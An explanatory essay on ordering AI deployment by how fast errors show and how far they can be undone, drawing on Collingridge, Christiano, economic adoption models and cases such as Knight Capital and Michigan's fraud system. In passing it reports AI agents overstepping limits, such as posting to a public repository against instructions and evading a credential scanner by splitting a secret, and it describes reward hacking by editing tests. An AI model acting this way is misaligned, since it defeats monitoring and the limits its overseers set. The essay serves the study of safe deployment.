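# Sequencing AI deployment so that errors show early and can be undone

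## What it means to start where errors show quickly and can be undone

Sequencing AI deployment means deciding which work people hand over to AI systems first, which later, and how fast. Under one proposal, organisations start with work where mistakes show quickly and people can undo them, expand each use in steps, and stay able to take the work back. The proposal is for a world where AI systems are useful but not yet trustworthy. They make errors, and some may be misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers or users intend.

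Suppose a company lets an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money) repair faults in its booking software. Each time the agent changes the code, automatic tests run, and within minutes an engineer can see whether the old functions still work. If a bad change reaches customers, bookings fail and people complain, and the engineer can restore yesterday's version because the company keeps every earlier one.

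Suppose a school district lets an AI system decide what mathematics pupils learn from age eleven, in what order and with what materials. Lessons may run smoothly for years, but it becomes clear whether the pupils can do the mathematics they need only when they take the leaving exam, go to college or start work, and by then they cannot get those years of schooling back.

The jobs differ in feedback delay, the time between an AI system's decision and the moment its real result is known to someone who can act on it. A teacher may notice in October that the class is lost, but the delay continues if the teacher has no say over the curriculum and no way to reach those who do. A passed test doesn't end the delay either, because it is a proxy measure, an early and easy measurement that stands in for a result known only later. The real result of a code change is how the software behaves for its users,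 and a security hole can go unnoticed for a long time. Software repair is therefore an easy case only for the faults that tests or customers catch.

They also differ in reversibility, meaning how fully someone can restore the state before a decision, who can do it, and how much effort and money it takes. One engineer can restore the old code in minutes. The district can bring back the old textbooks almost as easily, but restoring the curriculum doesn't undo the effect on pupils who have already used the new books. Extra lessons would be compensation, which makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, as a refund does.

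Rollback returns a system to an earlier version or state after someone finds a fault, but it does not necessarily undo the fault's effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a mild example. Staff had told an agent to report its results only on an internal channel, but it posted a new training method to a public code repository. The company quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same benchmark had already read it, and several later record entries cite it.

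### Three parts that can stand alone

The proposal combines an order for introducing AI to different uses, a way of widening each use, and the ability to undo errors. Someone can accept one of these parts and reject the others, though people often argue for or against all three together.

This approach ranks different jobs, putting software repair before curriculum design because errors in software repair surface sooner and are easier to reverse. The order holds even if the AI system is equally good at both.

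Staging concerns a single job. In a staged rollout, an organisation widens a system's use step by step, and each step depends on the results of the one before. The test a system must pass before each widening is called a gate. An organisation can stage a rollout without following the ranking, or follow the ranking without staging. A district that thinks its mathematics teaching is too poor to wait could reject the ranking and still begin with four schools, while a software company could follow the ranking and then switch the agent on across all its products in one afternoon.

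To undo an AI deployment, an organization needs to be able to roll back the system and to have fallback capacity, which means the people, skills, tools and contracts needed to do the work without the AI system. For example, a school district can restore an old version of its curriculum, but that is of little use if it has dismissed everyone who could teach it.

An example with invented figures shows why none of these can replace the others. Suppose the district has 10,000 pupils in each year group, and the AI's course for eleven-year-olds has a flaw that first shows in the exam at sixteen. Five year groups, or 50,000 pupils, will have taken the flawed course before the first exam results arrive. Limiting the rollout to schools that teach one in twenty of the pupils cuts that to 2,500, but the results arrive no sooner. A gate that opens after one good year would therefore open without any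 exam evidence. Fallback capacity doesn't help the pupils already affected, but it determines whether the district can stop once the results are in or must carry on for years while it hires and retrains.

### When the system supplies its own reports

All this would be sensible management for any faulty software. It matters more for AI because an AI system may also produce the reports people use to judge it.

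In the school district, the system that sets the curriculum would be a natural choice to mark the exercises, summarise progress for the school board and flag the schools that are falling behind. If its standard for understanding fractions is wrong, both the lessons and the marking will follow that standard. Scores will then rise without any deceit, because the same error affects both the work and how it is measured.

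Pressure to do well on the measure makes the problem worse. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. A curriculum tuned to raise test scores may drift towards whatever the test contains. A closely related problem is reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to earn high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. The booking-software agent could do this if it can edit the tests it has to pass.

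A misaligned system might go further and shape the evidence on purpose. Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI describes an agent that encountered an automatic scanner for login credentials. The agent split a credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. It told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner, so a person reading along could have caught it, but anyone relying on the scanner alone would have seen nothing wrong.

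Once the indicators are corrupt, people have to check outcomes in the world, such as whether customers get their bookings and how pupils do in an exam that the AI neither set nor marked. Outcomes are harder to misrepresent than reports, provided that someone independent of the system observes them. But they help only if they arrive before the damage is large or permanent, which is why the worry about corrupt indicators bears on the order of deployment. Where outcomes come back within the hour and a bad change loses an hour's bookings, people don't need to trust any report the system writes. In the curriculum case they would have to rely on those reports for five years. Christiano calls the favourable condition a low-stakes setting, meaning one where no small number of decisions matters much.

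### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the underlying idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but that both are rarely true at once. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his main example, the motor car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were plain, too much else depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that changing one developed technology requires changing many others.

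Collingridge thought that most attempts to solve the problem tried to improve the forecasts, which he considered hopeless for a new technology. He advised people instead to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and that they can remove the damage quickly and at little expense. This is close to combining a short feedback delay with high reversibility, and he wrote it down four decades before anyone applied it to language models.

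Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's practical advice went further than his much-quoted dilemma. Where nobody knows what a remedy will cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and preferred many small units, even though this gives up some economies of scale. For the school district, that would mean using several curricula side by side, none so embedded in exams, teacher training and purchasing that the district could not drop it.

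Croy's main objection is that monitoring and spare capacity cost money, and in the early days of a technology nobody can say how much of either is worth buying. If the car's effect on the air was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. Croy concludes that Collingridge cannot do without prediction, and that the defensible advice is the weaker claim that the options under development should always include some that are easy to correct.

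The objection is stronger in some settings than in others. A software company knows from long experience how much damage human programmers' mistakes do, so it can estimate how valuable quick correction is. A school district handing over its curriculum has much less experience to base an estimate on. For teaching, Croy himself favoured computer systems that inform teachers' decisions over systems that make the decisions, since a teacher can notice an unusual case and adapt. In the curriculum example, the AI would draft material and teachers would choose what to use. Some errors would then show up in the classroom within weeks, but a flaw that shows only in the exam would take just as long to find.

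Experience since 1980 has been better than the starkest reading of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. For example, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article adds that this counts as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature comes first.

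According to the same review, civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records even though their worst failures are rare, catastrophic and irreversible. Their operators relied on layers of redundant protection, on standard designs or a small number of sites, and on technically competent organisations that learned from minor failures. Quick correction of mistakes is therefore only one route to safety, but the alternative requires a good deal of engineering knowledge about how a system fails.

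### Iterative deployment and its critics

The best-known argument for gradual release today is OpenAI's, which the company calls "iterative deployment". In the current version, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and needs time to understand and integrate it. Altman, the company's chief executive, traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early language model whose release the company delayed for fear of misuse. He now calls that fear misplaced. He also says that iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

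OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fuller argument. If AI improves continuously, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. If it instead jumped in one step from toy problems to transforming the world, early practice would teach little, and the safest course would be to treat present systems with exaggerated caution. The argument therefore depends on an empirical claim about how closely each system resembles its successor.

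By July 2026 OpenAI had tied the idea more closely to pausing and rollback. During limited internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release), a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. This is a real example of staged deployment and rollback, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since the few users were all inside the company and the failures left a record.

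Iterative deployment covers only part of the proposal, however. It releases models in order of capability and can expand access from a few users to many, but it does not rank jobs by how soon errors show or how easily they can be undone. A school district and a software company might well receive the same new model on the same day. The standard for withholding a release is also disputed. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, objected that the 2025 post tips the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, almost nothing could stop a staged rollout from moving to its next stage.

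Critics of going slowly answer that caution delays benefits. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" when it tightened security and paused some training in the summer of 2026. Developers may also draw the wrong lessons from early stages, since good behaviour by a weaker model, or in an easy job, may not carry over to a stronger model or a harder job. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Rivals may not wait either, which is why OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* combines slower development with collective action among the leading companies and government measures to change their incentives.

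## Rating a use by how late its errors show and how much can be undone

Releasing models in order of capability leaves open which jobs should get them first. To settle that, a planner needs some way to compare booking software with a mathematics curriculum. A rough formula is enough for a first ranking:

Expected permanent loss = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × days until someone finds and stops the error × share of the harm that nobody can recover

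The first three factors multiply to the harm a faulty system does each day. The fourth extends this over the whole life of the fault, and the fifth removes whatever people can get back. Here are two uses, with invented figures, that have the same volume and the same accuracy:

| | Fault stopped early | Fault stopped late |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
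| Harm per error | $50 | $50 |
| Days until someone stops it | 1.5 | 180 |
| Total harm | $1,500 | $180,000 |
| Share nobody can recover | 10% | 80% |
| Permanent loss | $150 | $144,000 |

The slow use loses 960 times as much as the quick one, although an accuracy test before launch would have rated the two systems equal. Better accuracy could close the gap in principle, but the slow use would need an error rate of about 1 in 96,000, or one mistake every seven weeks at this volume. Few organisations could measure a rate that low, especially when each result takes half a year to arrive.

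The days in the formula run from the first wrong decision until the wrong decisions stop, so they include both the feedback delay and the time someone takes to act. Estimating the recoverable share requires deciding how much of the harm compensation undoes. A refund restores nearly everything to a customer who was overcharged last week, but much less to one who missed the rent because of the overcharge. The recoverable share also tends to fall as the days increase, because people spend money, lose records and base further decisions on the wrong one. A planner who holds the share fixed while the delay grows will underestimate the loss.

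Most uses have more than one kind of error, so it is safer to apply the formula to each kind separately and add the results than to use an average delay. Suppose that 99 in 100 of a coding agent's errors match the early column and one in 100, perhaps a security hole, matches the late column. The early errors cost about $150 and the late ones $1,440, so one percent of the errors causes about 90 percent of the loss, which an average delay would hide.

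Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, use a similar product in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapt the way banks estimate credit losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius". They also prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. The proof makes the strong assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but an organisation can often hold a payment or a deletion until a person approves it. Where the assumption does hold, the result exposes a weakness in the working formula. If the first error does all the damage, cutting the delay from 180 days to one prevents none of it, and an expected value may look tolerable only because the error is rare.

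### Christiano's low-stakes argument

The formula treats the error rate as fixed. In 2021 Christiano considered a system that its developers keep retraining on its own mistakes, and asked when those mistakes would do little harm in total. He proposed the low-stakes setting, where people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition concerns the job, so it can hold even for a system that nobody trusts. It rules out any job in which the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training, because retraining would come too late.

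The formal version follows a sequence of T decisions. Even if the system behaved perfectly after a given decision, some choices at that point would lead to a better future than others. The gap between the best and the worst is the most value that decision can lose. Christiano writes ρ (the Greek letter rho) for an upper limit on that gap across all the decisions, and this is how reversibility enters the argument. The gap is small for a bad code change if an engineer can restore the old version, since good behaviour afterwards repairs nearly everything, but it is large for deleting the only copy of the customer records.

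The latency, k, is the feedback delay counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to one decision only in time for the decision k places later, so the system has not yet learned from its latest k decisions. It can do at most ρ times k damage before a correction takes effect.

We can compare the real system with an aligned one of similar ability by starting from a run in which every decision is aligned and swapping in the real decisions one at a time. The losses from these swaps add up to the whole shortfall. If the developers can measure each loss and train on it, the shortfall equals the sum of the system's training errors. For some learning problems, mathematicians have proved that this sum grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, because the learner makes fewer mistakes as it goes. Christiano therefore aims for a total loss within O(ρk√T) of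 the aligned model's, where O means "up to some constant factor". He works through the case k = 1 and expects larger values of k to behave similarly.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T. For a million decisions, √T is 1,000. Ignoring the constant, a latency of 100 decisions gives an average loss of at most 0.1ρ, a tenth of the most that one decision can lose. A latency of 10,000 gives a limit of 10ρ, which is uninformative because no decision can lose more than ρ.

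In general, the guarantee is meaningful only once T exceeds k². For the system that makes 2,000 decisions a day, a delay of 1.5 days is 3,000 decisions, so T must exceed 9 million decisions, which takes about 12 years. With a delay of 180 days, it would take about 177,000 years. These are worst-case figures that leave out constants, and a real system may learn far faster, so they are not a sound basis for planning. But they do show that the experience needed grows with the square of the delay, so a wait 120 times as long requires 14,400 times as much experience.

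Because k counts decisions and not days, speeding up a system also raises the limit on its losses. If an organisation quadruples its daily volume while results still take a week to arrive, four times as many decisions pass before each correction. Over a year, the limit on the average loss per decision doubles, and the limit on the total loss rises eightfold.

Christiano acknowledges that the argument leaves a lot out. The square-root result holds for convex losses, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and every downhill step leads towards the lowest point. The error surfaces of neural networks are nothing like this. He gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from neural networks, and said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed, but he has no proof.

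The objective must also be good. The argument assumes that developers can measure how much harm each decision really did, and Christiano concedes that they cannot when the facts emerge only years later. They would then have to train on a proxy. He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and never claimed that low stakes would solve it.

He also warns that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong. If safeguards forced every large change to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, no single piece would matter much, but the situation could deteriorate through thousands of steps that no human understood. This may be the most important limit he describes for a planner, since the school curriculum is close to an example. No single lesson does much harm, and a school could replace any of them.

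### Four cases

The four cases below separate how quickly errors show from how much can be undone. These are easy to confuse because convenient examples do well on both. Two of the cases involve ordinary automated software rather than AI in today's sense, but the timing of their errors works the same way.

When an AI model forecasts a hurricane's path, its errors show within days. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of a storm's centre up to five days ahead, and satellites and aircraft later show where the centre actually is. The error is the distance between the two positions, which can be measured without the model. Forecasters normally issue a new forecast every six hours, so a better one soon replaces a bad one. People's responses to a forecast are much harder to reverse, since a town that did not evacuate cannot do so after the storm has hit. The same model with the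 same errors would therefore rate well as one source of advice among several, but much worse if it ordered evacuations by itself.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, also saw its error quickly. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router malfunctioned as the market opened. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last, which still held an old function that nobody had used for years. The new code reused that function's switch, so customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling.

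In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Other investors gained or lost money too, because the orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent.

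Knight made 4 million trades before anyone stopped the router, so in Christiano's terms k was very large, even though the delay was very short and the loss per trade was only about $115. The firm had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the earlier stages gave it nothing to learn from because the orders that would use the code began only on 1 August.

Zillow, an American property website, lost a similar amount far more slowly. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. On a November 2021 earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said that the plan had depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead. From tests on historical data, the company had concluded that it could stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, its margin per home was 5.76 percent in the second quarter, and it expected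 a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

The good quarter was also a forecasting error, since Barton said the company had missed in both directions. Because that error made money, it was easy to mistake for skill. In the third quarter the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to its statement to investors (Michigan Public, 2021). By the time it knew the prices on those sales, it had committed to thousands more purchases.

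Zillow's losses also continued as it closed the business. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, most of which were already under contract. Zillow could sell the houses, as Knight could sell its shares, but neither company could recover the difference between the purchase and sale prices.

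Officials could formally reverse the decisions of Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system at any time, but years passed before they did. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system searched unemployment claims for fraud and set the penalties. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had also been involved.

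Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the error rate at 93 percent, a figure that people still quote, but it reported an earlier and more partial check. The later review's lower figure is better because it covers far more cases. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so the accusation of fraud was false even though the overpayment was real.

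Reversing a finding took one official decision, but undoing its effects took much longer. The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. In early 2019 officials were still asking the public to help them find about 500 people who had not claimed their money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). According to a court order quoted by Michigan Public (2023), some people had paid, or lost their tax refunds, without any chance to give their side. A class action on their behalf ended in a $20 million settlement, which could only compensate people for the years they had lived with a fraud finding against them. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) dates the final approval to 29 January 2024, more than ten years after the program began.

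### Mistakes that make a use look safer than it is

The risk of an irreversible loss grows with the number of actions, so a planner who assesses actions one at a time, and nearly always finds each one harmless, will underestimate it. Shu and Wei (2026) give the standard correction in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. If each action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but the arithmetic is sound. If p is 1 in 100,000 and there are 2,000 actions a day, the chance of a loss is about 2 percent on the first day, 86 percent after 100 days and over 99.9 percent after a year.

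The formula assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model share its faults. When errors cluster, the chance of at least one loss is lower than the formula gives, but when losses do occur, many occur together. Nagaraj and Lee reach the related conclusion that adding more agents built on the same model does not spread their shared risk. Any scheme that sorts an agent's actions into classes, such as reading, writing and paying, therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action.

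Some harm also builds up without any single loss whose probability could be estimated, as in the cases of the curriculum and AI research. AI research is hard to rate because a flaw in one model can pass to the models it helps build.

Planners also go wrong when they rely on complaints to reveal errors. In Michigan, appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, about one in fourteen. A later review reversed about 70 percent of the remaining cases, so the lack of appeals did not show that those decisions were sound. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

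The appeals that people did bring were a strong warning, since the same auditor found that only 8 percent of them upheld the fraud finding. But appeals took time, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked above 26,000 in April 2015, according to a chart in the audit described by FOX 17 (2016), a local television station. The agency stopped the automatic decisions four months later.

Complaints are even less useful when the errors favour the people who might complain. A homeowner whom Zillow had overpaid had no reason to complain. Barton said that only about one in ten of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company. Sellers could turn down offers that were too low, so the homes Zillow bought may well have included more than their share of its overestimates. Barton did not give this as the cause of the losses, but it is a reason to measure the error rate on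 the decisions that take effect rather than on all the predictions a system makes.

Checking a random sample of decisions finds errors that nobody reports, provided that the checkers don't apply the same mistaken rule as the system. In Michigan, they might well have applied it. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an interim stage of the review, when officials were going through cases in which staff had been involved to some extent. In 72 percent of the reversals at that stage, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working in March as well.

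Federal officials disallowed this practice only later, so a clerk who checked fifty findings against the agency's own policy in 2013 might have approved most of them. Asking employers for week-by-week wages could have revealed the fault. The agency learned during its review that employers were often slow to supply those figures, so a proper check would have taken time and money, but it would have cost far less than ten years of refunds and litigation.

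People who see an error can't always stop it. Someone whom Michigan wrongly accused could know about the mistake as soon as the letter arrived, but had no power over the program. The automatic decisions went on for nearly two years.

Knight began receiving warnings an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the old function. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior people watched a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders.

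The SEC also found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's compliance reviews had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router failed. Rating a use requires asking who would notice a failure, what that person could switch off, and how many decisions the system would make in the meantime. Knight's staff had to work this out while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

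## Choosing which uses come first

Choosing which uses come first means considering the expected permanent loss from each, what people give up by waiting, and what they may learn in the meantime. Ranking by expected permanent loss alone would put a useless but harmless system first and a valuable but risky one last. Economists have built several models of this choice for AI, but they disagree about how fast to deploy it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology does harm.

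### A rule for adopting under an unknown risk

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology will be harmless or lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses.

If the disaster happens, sectors return to the old technology where they can. A sector that has switched has a probability η of being stuck with the new one, which then keeps doing damage. The paper's example is close to the school district's problem. Once secondary schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even after everyone can see that pupils learn less.

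In this model people learn by waiting. μ (mu) is the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As long as no disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. With those values, μ falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty.

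A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, times the chance that the sector cannot go back, times the value of everything it then loses. In symbols, the sector should switch if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technology, and gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it does there after a disaster. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, not Christiano's ρ. The first term in the brackets is the present value of the output the sector loses because it can't return to the old technology. The second is the present value of the damage the new technology continues to do, minus what it still produces.

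Suppose a new technology is already 20 percent better than the old one. That figure is invented, but the other values are the paper's: ρ = 0.04, gₒ = 0.02 and α = 1. The sector gains 0.20 a year by switching. At the paper's lowest damage value, δ = 1, the damage exactly cancels the output of a stuck sector, so the sector loses its old output for good. That loss is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.02) = 50 years of production. The chance of a disaster this year is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 50 × η, or half of η.

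| Chance of being stuck (η) | Damage (δ) | Yearly growth of the new technology | Gain this year | Expected loss | Switch now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | any | 0.20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | any | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.22 | No |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.8% | 0.20 | 1.25 | No |

The sectors in the top two rows differ only in how easily they can undo a deployment, and that difference alone reverses the decision. Planners can also change reversibility. An organisation that keeps its fallback capacity lowers its η, which moves a use earlier in the sequence even if the AI doesn't improve.

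"No" in the table means "not yet". The sector in the second row should switch after about five and a half quiet years if the new technology stays 20 percent better, or after about three if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

The last row illustrates how a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. If damage grows by 3.8 percent a year while people discount the future at 4 percent, harm many decades away weighs almost as much as harm today. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damage instead stays constant, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

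As an illustration, the authors let δ range from 1 to 5 across sectors, set η at 0.5 and start the two technologies at equal quality. On the best path, faster growth in the new technology means that the first sectors switch earlier but full adoption comes later. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and full adoption comes after about 43. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the first sectors switch after about 9 years and full adoption comes after almost 60. Reducing η to 0.1 brings full adoption in the 2.6 percent case forward to about 22 years.

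These dates are not reliable forecasts. The authors got their 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they simply assumed that half of the sectors would be stuck. They say the uncertainty about these values is huge. Comparing η = 0.5 with η = 0.1 is more useful than either date, because it shows how much of the delay comes from irreversibility.

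The rule does not account for feedback delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone knows about a disaster as soon as it happens, so each year without one is good news. In Michigan, few people appealed against their fraud findings, but this was weak evidence that the findings were correct. If harm takes five years to show, as in the curriculum example, the first five years without visible harm provide no information, and μ should stay at 20 percent throughout. A planner who applies the rule to a use with slow feedback should therefore start counting years without harm only when the first real results come in, and should add the damage done before then to the expected loss.

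### Why firms may adopt in the opposite order

A firm makes the same comparison as the planner but counts only the damage it bears itself. Suppose that a firm in the sector in the third row of the table bears 1 of the total damage of 3. Its own expected loss is 0.05, so it switches at once to gain 0.20, although the expected loss to everyone is 0.22.

Firms can also get the order wrong, because they adopt first where the damage to themselves is lowest. If AI does the least damage to firms in the sectors where it most harms others, they will adopt it in exactly the reverse of the best order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. This is a prediction from incentives, and it needs to be checked against how companies have actually behaved.

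A tax on using the new technology could correct both the speed and the order of adoption if the government set a separate rate for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. In the example that is 0.17, which cuts the firm's gain to 0.03, less than its own expected loss of 0.05, so the firm waits. But the government would need a damage estimate for every sector, and a single rate would delay adoption without changing the order.

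The authors also consider a policy they call a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a small supervised trial. Sectors below a chosen level of damage adopt freely, and the government bars the others until a set date. The authors prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, as long as firms bear less than the full damage. Unlike a single tax rate, it can change the order in which sectors adopt. In the extreme case where the sectors that harm others most harm themselves least, the best single tax rate delays every sector until the same day, and a sandbox does at least as well. Combining the tax and the sandbox is better than using either alone.

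The sandbox helps a government with poor information because it requires only a rough sorting of sectors, much like the one behind the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The paper's sorting is by damage because its main model gives every sector the same η, the chance of being stuck with a use. In the adoption rule, however, η multiplies the whole loss. Anyone drawing up such a list in practice should therefore hold back the sectors where damage and the chance of being stuck are jointly high, and let through a damaging use that people can quickly withdraw.

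### When people learn only by using the technology

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and reaches very different advice. In their model, people learn about the danger even if no sector has adopted the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. He assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

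His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt the technology, from x = 0 (no use) to x = 1 (full use). If the technology is harmful, the chance that people find out before the second period equals x. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, the chance of harm is 30 percent, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

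In the first period, each unit of use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average. In the second, the planner adopts fully unless harm has come to light. The chance of getting the benefit of 1 is therefore 1 − 0.3x. The chance of suffering the damage of 3 is 0.3(1 − x), because the technology must be harmful and nobody must have noticed. If people can reverse the adoption, the total value is

0.1x + 0.9 × [(1 − 0.3x) − 3 × 0.3(1 − x)] = 0.09 + 0.64x

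This rises with x all the way to 1, so the planner should adopt fully at once. If people cannot reverse the adoption, there is a further cost. With probability 0.3x they discover the harm and must live with x units of use, each of which loses 2 per period. The total becomes

0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²

This is highest at x = 0.64/1.08, or about 59 percent. The solution in the January 2024 conference draft contains an algebra error and would give 77 percent for these figures. The error does not affect the overall conclusions, which Gans (2025) repeated in the journal version.

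Repeating the calculation for other chances of harm gives the best level of use in the first period:

| Chance of harm | If nobody can learn anything | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full | None |

If adoption is reversible, the planner should go ahead whenever the chance of harm is below about 49 percent. When the chance is above 33 percent, the first period loses money on average, but the planner accepts that loss to find out whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful, since the technology may yet prove harmful, but it gives a mild pessimist a reason to try some of it.

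Gans's result supports fast adoption only when feedback is quick and adoption is reversible, though it is sometimes read as a case for speed in general. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes it as turning the precautionary argument on its head. At a 40 percent chance of harm, full reversible adoption is worth trying in Gans's model because its results show by the second period whether the technology is harmful. But suppose full use of a harmful technology revealed the harm only one time in ten by then, as might happen with a curriculum. A first period with no sign of harm would lower the chance of harm only from 40 to 37.5 percent. Continuing would still bring a loss on average, so the planner should not start, because the trial could not change the decision.

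Both models therefore support early adoption where people can notice harm quickly and reverse the decision. They differ mainly on irreversible uses, where the disagreement depends on whether testing can reveal the harm. Gans thinks that lab learning works when what is being studied behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials do, but works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a tutoring system makes arithmetic mistakes, but they will have trouble finding out there whether pupils stop trying once they all have one.

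### How much use it takes to learn

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to use, which is why his planner adopts everything at once when adoption is reversible. This assumption is probably the least realistic part of his model, because the first hundred users of a faulty product usually reveal more than the next hundred.

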